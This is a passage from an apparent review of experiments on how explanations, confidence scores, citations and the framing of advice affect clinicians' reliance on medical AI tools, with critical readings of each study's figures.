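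Two other imaging experiments found little or no extra accuracy from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when heat maps were added to the predictions, but the gain from the heat maps was not significant. The review judged only eight of its studies (15.7%) to be at low risk of bias.

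*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested a tool that names a mole's suspicious features and marks where they are. The study included 116 clinicians, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data. The explanations did not improve their accuracy compared with AI support without explanations, but did increase their trust in the tool and in their own diagnoses. In a later experiment, explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. In the ultrasound, brain scan and 116-clinician melanoma experiments, participants always saw explanations last, so practice may account for part of any small gain.

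Clinicians' trust in an explanation format is also a poor guide to which one to choose. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with a conversational AI that presented its explanations as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The doctors trusted highlighted text most, while decision trees took the least mental effort and flowcharts took the most time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. But the doctors were choosing from only three options and were right about 96% of the time, so no format had much room to improve accuracy. Every condition included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether having one was better than having none.

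### Good advice with bad reasons

Whether an explanation is sound matters only if clinicians take it into account. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using a tool that recommends insulin doses. Eight clinicians set doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the tool's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds.

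The researchers measured error as the distance from doses chosen by three specialists. Error fell from 1.14 units when clinicians worked alone to 1.01 when they saw the tool's dose and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation, but the further drop from adding the explanation was not significant. Confidence rose at each step, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10. Both junior and senior clinicians became more confident, but only the juniors were significantly more accurate with the explained advice than alone.

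For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the listed factors and their contributions without telling the clinicians, so that the reasons contradicted medical knowledge. The tool's benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. Clinicians evidently respond to the content of an explanation, at least some of the time.

It is harder to say whether the doctors responded badly, because He and colleagues scored benefit by combining accuracy with confidence. A doctor who kept a good dose but felt less sure of it could receive a lower score, even though feeling less sure is a sensible reaction to nonsensical reasons. The experiment also gave bad reasons for the tool's ordinary recommendations and did not include deliberately wrong doses. It therefore shows that poor explanations can reduce a tool's benefit, but not that good ones help doctors catch its mistakes.

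The way the team improved its explanations raises another problem. Three specialists helped the engineers add rules that kept the explanations consistent with medical knowledge. For one patient, the original explanation listed a drop in insulin before lunch and a rise in blood glucose after lunch as a reason for a lower dose, while the revised version listed the same combination as a reason for a higher dose. Across 40 cases, the share of listed items that specialists judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

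He and colleagues treat the original version as a faulty explanation. But if the dosing model itself had responded to the pattern in the wrong direction, the new rule would have hidden the fault. Explanations that match medical knowledge are easier to accept, but a doctor can use them to find errors only if they also match what the model did.

Interviews suggest that some clinicians don't use explanations to check a tool's advice. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, researchers showed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses a correct warning that a patient was about to deteriorate, with reasons from two methods. One method's main reason was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the other's reasons matched it. Most of the clinicians weren't greatly concerned by such discrepancies as long as the alert was accurate. This is reasonable for someone who relies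 on the tool's track record. But a nurse on the ward doesn't yet know whether the alert is accurate, and if she would accept it with either set of reasons, the reasons can't help her find out.

### Fluent text and wrong diagnoses

Generated text makes explanations easier to read, and one experiment found that it also improved doctors' accuracy. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short history and a scan. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's answer as either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

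Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors to identify and correct the model's errors. Their own figures support this only in part:

| What the radiologist saw | Accuracy of the AI's first answer | How often radiologists gave the AI's wrong answer |
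|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 25 to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% | 63 to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists repeated the AI's wrong answers much less often with step-by-step reasoning than with a list, but about as often as with a plain diagnosis. Part of the gain must therefore have come from something other than avoiding the AI's errors. One possibility is that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its answers more accurate. The reasoning group still did better after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for the AI's correctness. The advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in all three forms, though this left fewer cases to compare.

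The list's poor result is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't fix on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options wrongly seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. If the right diagnosis is missing, a long list may be worse than a single answer that the doctor feels free to doubt.

The largest comparison of explanation types, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), covered skin conditions and included 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Each participant saw 12 images and received one of four kinds of help: a prediction with only the model's confidence, or the same prediction with a heat map, similar images or text written by GPT-4V.

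The public had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. They were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with AI. The tool was right on ten of the 12 images, and its effect on people's accuracy depended heavily on whether it was right:

| Help received | Change when the tool was right | Change when the tool was wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
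| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Generated text | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Generated text produced the largest overall gain in accuracy, but also the largest loss when the tool was wrong. It made people follow the tool more without helping them judge when they should. Compared with showing the prediction alone, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the tool was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the tool was wrong. If those effects held for other tools, generated text would raise average accuracy whenever a tool was right more than about 58% of the time, so a company that reported only average accuracy would nearly always find that its explanations worked.

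The text could mislead because it contained real observations. In one case, the model wrongly classified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the text included the observation that the mole's two halves did not match, a recognised warning sign. Someone without medical training had no way of knowing that harmless moles can show it too. When the tool was right, people followed generated text more readily than heat maps or similar images, even if dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor. Liao and Sundar had predicted something like this with their imagined patient, Eric, who takes the existence of an explanation as a sign of quality.

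### Did the doctors really resist?

The primary care doctors had a harder task. They had to name the condition themselves, from a pool of images covering 34 conditions, and their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time before they saw any advice. The bare prediction helped most, raising this by 25.8 percentage points, compared with 17.7 for generated text. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.268), so it does not establish that these doctors were less accurate with generated text than with the bare prediction.

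Xu and colleagues also report that wrong advice had very little effect on the doctors' accuracy, and describe them as resilient. This is hard to judge because the doctors were nearly always wrong to begin with and had few correct answers to lose. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the tool's wrong one would have relied on bad advice without any change in her accuracy. The RSR, the rate at which people keep right answers against wrong advice, would have been calculated from only a handful of cases.

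A second measure has a similar weakness. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they misdiagnosed every case that the tool got wrong. That would include a doctor who ignored the tool but couldn't identify those two or three conditions on her own.

There is better evidence that expertise helps. Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, and a larger share of the students than of the doctors were deferential. People with more experience of skin conditions were also less likely to be deferential. Generated text did help the doctors in one way, because their confidence matched their accuracy more closely with it than without AI. A doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a colleague or refer the patient. But the doctors' resistance may depend on forming their own view first. When they saw the advice before answering, the share who were deferential rose most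 with generated text, by 19 percentage points.

### Why some studies find better-matched reliance

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, the 2026 scoping review of 140 studies, is more favourable to explanations. It found 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, including confidence scores, and 38 of them reported that such features made the tool easier to interpret and improved diagnostic accuracy. Some of these 38 were also among the 22 that found problems with particular formats, such as more mental effort or over-reliance. Eleven of the 57 studies that measured trust found that clinicians' trust matched the tool's competence.

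Researchers in one of those eleven studies used the right test by varying whether the recommendations were correct. Clinicians who saw explanations were better than those who did not at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But the review also lists this study among the few in which reliance was linked to over-reliance or similar biases, so even this result is mixed.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers measured. Only six of the 57 studies measured calibration, so at least five of the eleven favourable ones must have inferred well-matched trust from something else, such as higher accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that persuaded clinicians to agree would have improved their accuracy, whether or not it helped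 them think.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on the task. A radiologist can check a written chain of reasoning against the scan, because the reasoning refers to things she can see. An intensive care doctor who reads that blood pressure and age contributed to a suggested dose already knows both figures, and the explanation doesn't show why they justify that dose rather than a smaller one. Even when an explanation highlights something visible, as with the biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' study, the clinician may not understand what the highlighted feature means.

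Less experienced clinicians seem to have more to learn from a good explanation, but they may also be more easily misled by a bad one. Several people interviewed about intensive care alerts thought complex cases called for more explanation, and two thought junior staff needed it most. In the insulin study, however, junior clinicians were also the most harmed by bad reasons. Among the public in the dermatology study, people who deferred to the tool had been less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%), so those who most needed help were also the easiest to mislead. Training may reduce the risk. The scoping review reports better performance and more appropriate reliance in studies that taught people how to use the tool and its explanations, particularly among novices.

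A hospital can test which of these effects dominates among its own staff. It would give clinicians past cases with known answers, including enough that the tool gets wrong, and show half of them the tool's prediction with an explanation and the other half the prediction alone. Some cases should be ones that clinicians often get right unaided, so that the test can show whether the tool leads them to abandon right answers. If the group with explanations corrects more of its own mistakes but also abandons more of its right answers, the explanations are persuading clinicians to follow the tool whether it is right or wrong.

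## Do confidence scores, cited sources and stated limitations help?

To use an explanation, a clinician has to judge the tool's reasons. Designers have other ways of showing how far she can rely on an output, such as a confidence score, a list of sources, or a statement of where the tool tends to fail. Each can mislead her if it doesn't match how the tool performs.

### What "90% confident" should mean

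A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right, so about nine in ten outputs marked 90% should be correct.

Suppose a tool reports 90% confidence in its readings of 100 chest X-rays and 60% confidence in its readings of another 100. A radiologist working alone reads 75 of each hundred correctly, so she sensibly follows the tool at 90% and uses her own judgment at 60%.

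| Score on screen | Radiologist alone | Tool, if the score is calibrated | Tool, if the score is overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75 right | 90 right | 70 right |
| 60% | 75 right | 60 right | 60 right |

With the calibrated score she gets 90 + 75 = 165 films right, compared with 150 on her own. With the overconfident score she gets 70 + 75 = 145, which is worse than she would have done without the tool, even though she followed the score exactly.

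AI models are often overconfident. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research from 2017 showing that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated, and language models often report high confidence in wrong answers. A developer can correct the scores by comparing past ones with outcomes. If the tool was right in only 70% of the cases it scored at 90%, the developer relabels that score as 70%. The tool's diagnoses stay the same, but the radiologist now knows to use her own judgment on those films too.

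However, calibration alone is not enough. A tool that is right 80% of the time and shows "80%" on every film is perfectly calibrated, but its score, like the logo in the earlier example, gives no information about which films it is more likely to get wrong. A score that varies helps only if she does better than the tool on the films where its confidence is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

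A single percentage can also hide how little an image resembles the data a model was trained on. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used a skin-lesion model with two scores out of 100, one for how likely a lesion was to be a melanoma and a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the training data. One lesion scored 98 for melanoma but only 11 for reliability.

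### Scores in front of clinicians

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The tool was 81% accurate. The clinicians worked first alone, then with the tool's diagnosis, then with percentages added, and later with the tumour's location as well.

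Clinicians trusted the advice less, agreed with it less and took longer when the tool's top percentage was below 90% than when they saw a diagnosis without a score, which is how a low score should work. Rezaeian and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their other conclusion, that high scores increased trust and caused over-reliance. The rise in trust was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high scores and by 8.7 points with low scores, but in their results table only the smaller fall is marked as significant. The margins of error should be similar, so the two p-values may be swapped. If so, the only significant fall was on the low-score images, which were probably harder anyway. The researchers did not assign the scores at random, and every clinician went through the stages in the same order.

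A randomized trial gives a clearer picture of the trade-off. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, had 30 pharmacists check whether the pills in a bottle matched the prescription. Half saw green ticks for features such as colour and shape. The other half also saw a histogram of the model's predicted probabilities, which showed how much its predictions varied. The table gives the share of correct decisions:

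| Tool's advice | Pills in the bottle | Ticks only | Ticks and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Right | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Accept | Wrong | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Reject | Right | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Reject | Wrong | 91.8% | 96.1% |

The histogram group did better in three of the four situations and generally decided faster. But they did worse in the first situation, which made up 60 of the 100 bottles, so their overall accuracy was slightly lower (93.1% against 94.2%). The second row, the most important for safety, covers only two bottles per pharmacist. The difference there is about 25 correct decisions out of 30 instead of 23.

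Lester and colleagues prefer the histogram because an unnecessary second check does less harm than a wrong drug. That is reasonable, but the first row matters even more in a real pharmacy, where dispensing errors affect about 1.5% of prescriptions, whereas 24% of the bottles in the trial contained the wrong pills. An average US community pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week. At the trial's rejection rates, the histogram would lead its pharmacists to reject roughly 60 more correct bottles in that time.

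Other results are mixed. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classifying blood cells saw uncertainty scores but still agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. Scores evidently don't eliminate over-reliance, though this test can't show whether they reduce it. Their format may matter. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a skin cancer screening experiment in which users adjusted their reliance more appropriately when they saw uncertainty as a frequency, such as "right in 9 of 10 similar cases".

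Clinicians may also notice signs of uncertainty that nobody designed as a confidence score. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists looking for early cancer in oesophageal videos. The tool's heat map sometimes stayed on a suspicious area and sometimes flickered. The map was stable in 82.2% of the cases where endoscopists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but in only 37.5% of the cases where they changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. The flicker may therefore have provided useful information, although the study did not test a displayed confidence score.

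### When the tool withholds its answer

A tool can also hide answers that fall below a confidence threshold, as Browne and colleagues suggested. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues that this would save clinicians the work of checking weak suggestions, but the benefit depends on clinicians deciding as they would without the tool whenever it shows no answer.

Confidence scores, cited sources and stated limitations may not help. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, like those in their earlier test of explanations. An AI tool gave a separate prediction for each of the three possible diagnoses, and the clinicians chose the treatments. For some clinicians, the tool replaced its wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you".

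For conditions the tool got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time when working alone, 50% when they saw the wrong prediction, and 55% when the tool withheld it. Withholding wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed 42% of the treatments patients needed, about the same as when they saw the wrong predictions (41%) and more than when they worked alone (31%).

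Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm that a withheld prediction was not evidence for or against the patient having the condition. Some may have treated it as a "no" anyway, much as a doctor might read a green readmission score as proof of safety. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention away from the missing one. Clinicians who had used decision support before missed only slightly more treatments than when working alone, but they were more likely to be older and physicians, so experience may not be the reason.

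The test also favored the tool, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction and very few right ones. A real tool would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would show some wrong ones and hide more right ones.

### What interviews about uncertainty can show

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* reports interviews with psychologists at an online clinic in Denmark, who valued seeing how uncertain the tool's estimates were. The tool used patients' questionnaires to estimate which of four treatments, such as those for depression or panic disorder, would suit them. It displayed each estimate as a violin plot, a shape that is widest at the most likely values. A short, fat shape around 70% means that the true figure is probably close to 70%, while a long, thin one means that it could be much higher or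 lower.

The plots matched the psychologists' experience that such decisions are often ambiguous. The psychologists were willing to rely on the tool for low-risk work like screening patients before an interview, if it had safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk. They also wanted continuing evidence of how well it performed.

Interviews like these can show whether clinicians understand a display, how they interpret it, and where they would refuse to use the tool, but not whether the display makes them better at rejecting wrong predictions. The psychologists explored invented patient records while talking to a researcher, and nobody counted how often they followed good or bad advice.

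### Uncertainty inside generated text

A language model's confidence can vary from sentence to sentence, and a single score for the whole answer hides that variation. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed displays on 192 laypeople. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on uncertain words.

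None of the displays improved accuracy. The shaded words raised people's rate of agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and agreement rose whether the model was right or wrong. The diagram did not increase agreement, but it made people check the model's answers less. They opened the model's links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less.

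The diagram may have felt like a check in itself, but its scores came from the same model as the answers, so Nickel's caution about systems that report on their own reliability applies. Uncertainty was also calculated and drawn differently across the displays, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of finer detail. Doctors might use the same displays differently because they know more medicine.

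### Describing the whole tool

Model cards and similar labels describe a tool in general, and their effects on doctors seem modest. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 420 US family and internal medicine physicians about an imaginary tool called MedAssist. They used a SMART vignette, which presents a story in stages and randomly assigns what comes next. The physicians considered either prescribing an antidepressant or referring a patient for an ADHD assessment, and received either more or less information about the tool.

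The extra information did not significantly change doctors' confidence in the decision or their view of the tool's effectiveness. Kim and colleagues suggest that overloaded doctors may not respond to more information. In the team's earlier study, a slightly fuller description made patients more comfortable with a tool.

The result does not show that labels are useless. Kim and colleagues expected more information to raise confidence, but a good label should sometimes lower it. The survey also did not test whether better-informed doctors were better at rejecting wrong advice, and helping them do that is the main purpose of describing a tool's weaknesses.

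Doctors do say they use performance figures. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of a chest X-ray triage tool, one doctor recalled learning at a briefing that the tool's sensitivity was high, which reassured her that a film it reported as normal probably was normal. Her reasoning is sound if the figure holds for her patients, because a highly sensitive tool misses few abnormal films.

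Disclosing a model's weaknesses can unexpectedly increase trust in it, at least among the public. In a preregistered study by Ventura and colleagues, 418 laypeople in the UK judged 15 of the skin-lesion model's predictions. One group first learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the prediction. This group's average trust was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 in the group that received the least information.

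People may have taken the disclosure as a sign of honesty, but example predictions may also explain the difference in trust between the group that learned about the weakness and the low-information group, because only the first group saw them. That group's trust did not differ significantly from that of a third group, which saw one confident and one unconfident example without the warning. Whether the disclosure brought trust closer to the model's real performance depended on how the researchers measured performance.

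Developers can't assume that admitting a weakness will make users cautious. The warning that brightness could mislead the model was also hard to apply, because someone looking at a single photograph can't easily tell whether this has happened.

### Do citations support the text?

Language-model tools for doctors often cite sources, which, unlike confidence scores, seem to offer evidence from outside the model. Early tools often cited papers that didn't exist. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* could verify only 60 of 162 references from a tool that used GPT-4. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, 49% of citations about orthopaedic guidelines had every bibliographic detail right, though even a small typing error counted as a failure. An accurate reference can still fail to support the sentence it follows.

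Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 language models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections of US guidelines. They told the models to back each claim with an exact quotation, then used a separate model to check whether the quotations supported every detail of the claim. The share of fully supported claims ranged from 13% to 78%.

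Most of the better models' failures were partial. Claude Opus 5 supplied an exact quotation for 98% of its claims, but only 37% were fully supported. For example, a quotation might confirm that a patient should start a drug but omit the dose. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share rose to 85%. The guidelines did support many of the claims, but a doctor could not have confirmed this from the quotations on the screen.

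Apparent support strongly affects what doctors do. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then see a tool's answer with its sources, judge whether each source supported it, and answer again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Chanda and colleagues also calculated the RAIR and RSR:

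| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, tool right: doctor switched (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, tool wrong: doctor held firm (RSR) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors usually gave up their own right one. But apparent support was also informative, since the tool was right on 93% of questions where most of the doctors who gave a rating saw a supportive source, and on 66% of the others. In the 144 disagreements in the middle column, doctors ended up right 101 times, but would have been right 121 times if they had always followed the tool. They were wrong to trust some citations, but rejecting good advice led to more wrong answers.

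Because every doctor saw the citations, the experiment can't show that they caused these changes. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more kindly, despite instructions to rate the two separately. The wrong answers that seemed to have support may also have been harder to spot.

### Do doctors check the sources?

Chanda and colleagues required doctors to assess the sources, but doctors in a busy clinic don't have to. Evidence about ordinary practice comes mainly from interviews. Some US and Dutch primary care doctors in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* checked a model's references, while others relied on their own knowledge or gut feeling. German trainees in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* most often compared answers with guidelines and resources they already used. One trainee pointed out that noticing an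 error requires some prior knowledge.

We can't tell from these accounts how often doctors open a citation, since people may remember the times they checked better than the times they didn't. A hospital could find out from click records, though a click doesn't prove that anyone read the page. Satisfaction can't replace those records, because in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians' satisfaction with a model's answers did not track the measured quality of its citations.

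Quoting the source passage beside each claim would spare doctors from searching a long guideline. They would still need to compare the quotation closely with the claim, because a quotation that supports the drug but not the dose can look just as convincing as one that supports both. A tool could help by marking details the quotation doesn't support, if its developer has confirmed through testing that the marks are accurate.

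## Do the wording, timing and recording of advice change how far clinicians follow it?

A designer can add explanations, confidence scores or citations, or can keep the information the same and change how the tool words its advice, when the advice appears, or whether the hospital keeps a record of it. These latter changes are easy to make, and several experiments have measured their effects when the advice is wrong.

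### A recommendation or a flag

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of wording the same advice. The participants were 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

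The advice came from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers used only 2,000 short example sentences to bias one version, which then suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag for risk of violence in the cases where the model would have recommended calling the police, and no flag in the rest.

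Without AI, clinicians were no more likely to call the police for one group than another. Biased recommendations raised the odds of a police call by 54% for African-American men and 49% for Muslim men. A clinician who would call the police for 30 of 100 white men would then do so for about 40 of 100 otherwise similar African-American men. Biased flags produced no significant difference.

Adam and colleagues also measured how much a suggestion to call the police multiplied the odds that people did so. A value of 1 means that it had no effect:

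| | Fair model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, recommendation | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| Clinicians, flag | 1.57 | 0.87 (not significant) |
| Non-experts, recommendation | 2.87 | 3.82 |
| Non-experts, flag | 1.18 (not significant) | 0.99 (not significant) |

The flag had no detectable influence on non-experts even when the model was fair, so the milder wording seems to have reduced their reliance on both the fair and the biased model. More encouragingly, clinicians still followed the fair model's flags to some extent. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it called for the police so often. But the margins of error for 1.57 and 0.87 overlap, so clinicians may not have treated the two models' flags differently. The study measured bias and agreement, not whether each decision was correct.

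A recommendation tells the clinician what to do, so once she accepts it her task is finished. A flag tells her only about the risk of violence, and she must still decide whether that risk calls for the police. In Nickel's terms, a flag invites her to hand over less authority. Anchoring may also contribute. *Do as AI say* (2021) found that physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether they were told it came from an AI or a person. The paper suggests that a stated diagnosis can fix a doctor's attention on features that fit it.

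Part of the difference may arise because the recommendation group saw advice on every call, some of it recommending the police and some recommending medical help, while the flag group saw advice on only some calls. Opposing recommendations would be expected to separate people's decisions more than a flag on some calls and nothing on others.

### A box on the film and a result on file

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot study of two other features: a box around the suspicious region of a chest X-ray, and a statement that the AI's result would be saved. Six radiologists took part, but the analysis excludes one who did not fully believe the cover story. Each radiologist read the same 90 films four times, at least a month apart, and said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

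The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the others they saw the label "normal" or "abnormal", which they thought came from an AI program. In fact a researcher had chosen the labels and made 12 of them wrong, calling four cancers normal and eight films without cancer abnormal. The table shows how often radiologists made the corresponding mistake on those 12 films:

| Session | False negatives (cancers labelled normal) | False positives (cancer-free films labelled abnormal) |
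|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

False negatives fell from 33.0% to 20.7% in the session with boxes. This is curious because a box appeared only when the label was "abnormal", so the cancers in that column never had one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other films saved the radiologists effort and left them more attention for films without a box. That is possible, but the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the films for the fourth time. The sample was also tiny. Five radiologists read four films each, so the improvement amounts to two or three readings out of 20.

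With the box, radiologists also recommended follow-up for more of the cancers that the AI had correctly labelled, so they were not simply paying less attention to the tool. This is an advantage over the flag in the crisis-line experiment. If a larger study with the sessions in random order found the same result, it would be good evidence for boxes.

When radiologists believed the AI's result would be kept, they ordered more unnecessary scans (86.0% against 80.5%). The difference was statistically significant and amounted to about two readings in 40. The difference in false negatives was not statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues think that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when the disagreement is recorded, because agreeing seems legally safer. The experiment carried no legal risk and affected no patients, so it can't show how strong this pressure would be in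 a hospital.

A hospital that deleted the results couldn't work out how often the tool was wrong, or whether its staff rejected correct outputs. It could instead keep the results in a separate audit file and tell radiologists who can see it, though some might still feel watched. Neither deleting the results nor showing boxes made the wrong labels harmless. Even with boxes, radiologists missed these four cancers far more often than they did without AI.

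### Thinking before seeing the advice

The checkpoints described earlier are cognitive forcing functions, interruptions meant to make people think before they decide. Medicine already uses others, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions for AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. In the first, people had to click a button to request the advice. In the second, they answered before seeing it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

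The 199 participants were online workers, not clinicians. They looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The simulated AI was right about the ingredient three times in four. This is how often people picked the right one:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

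When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled accuracy, though people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%, as people made less use of good advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so designers can't use this experiment to choose among them.

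People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the forcing designs significantly improved performance when the AI was wrong only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. In a hospital, a compulsory pause might therefore mainly help staff who would have paused anyway.

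### Committing first in the clinic

Results from clinicians give less support for making people answer before they see the AI's advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside the X-rays. The other eight recorded their own findings before seeing the output and could then revise them.

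Radiologists who committed first marked 65% of the findings that the AI flagged as present, compared with 71% in the other group. They followed both good and bad advice less often. On the findings where experts were expected to agree most, and the right answer was therefore clearest, they were more accurate than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Both differences are imprecise because there were so few radiologists.

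After committing to their answers, the radiologists revised only 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's, much like the dermatologists who barely moved their sliders. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The design was meant to encourage careful comparison, but it may have led them to regard the case as settled.

Committing first did not lengthen reading time, which averaged about three minutes per film in both groups, but the radiologists who did it rated the AI as less useful. A compulsory wait would add a more predictable amount of time. At thirty seconds per film, the Thai radiologists described earlier, who read about 31 chest X-rays daily, would spend about 15 more minutes a day.

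A randomized trial found that having physicians answer before consulting a language model had little effect on their acceptance of its advice but may have lowered the quality of some decisions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Physicians in one group consulted it from the start, while those in the other reached their own answers first and then asked for a second opinion.

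| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with AI | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Would use the tool in daily work | 96% | 95% |

Physicians scored 75% before seeing any advice. The AI-first and physician-first groups did not differ significantly in overall score or time, but the AI-first group scored significantly higher on final diagnoses and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. When Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the physician-first group took significantly longer, by 92 seconds per case. The physicians had volunteered for a study of AI, so their enthusiasm may not be typical.

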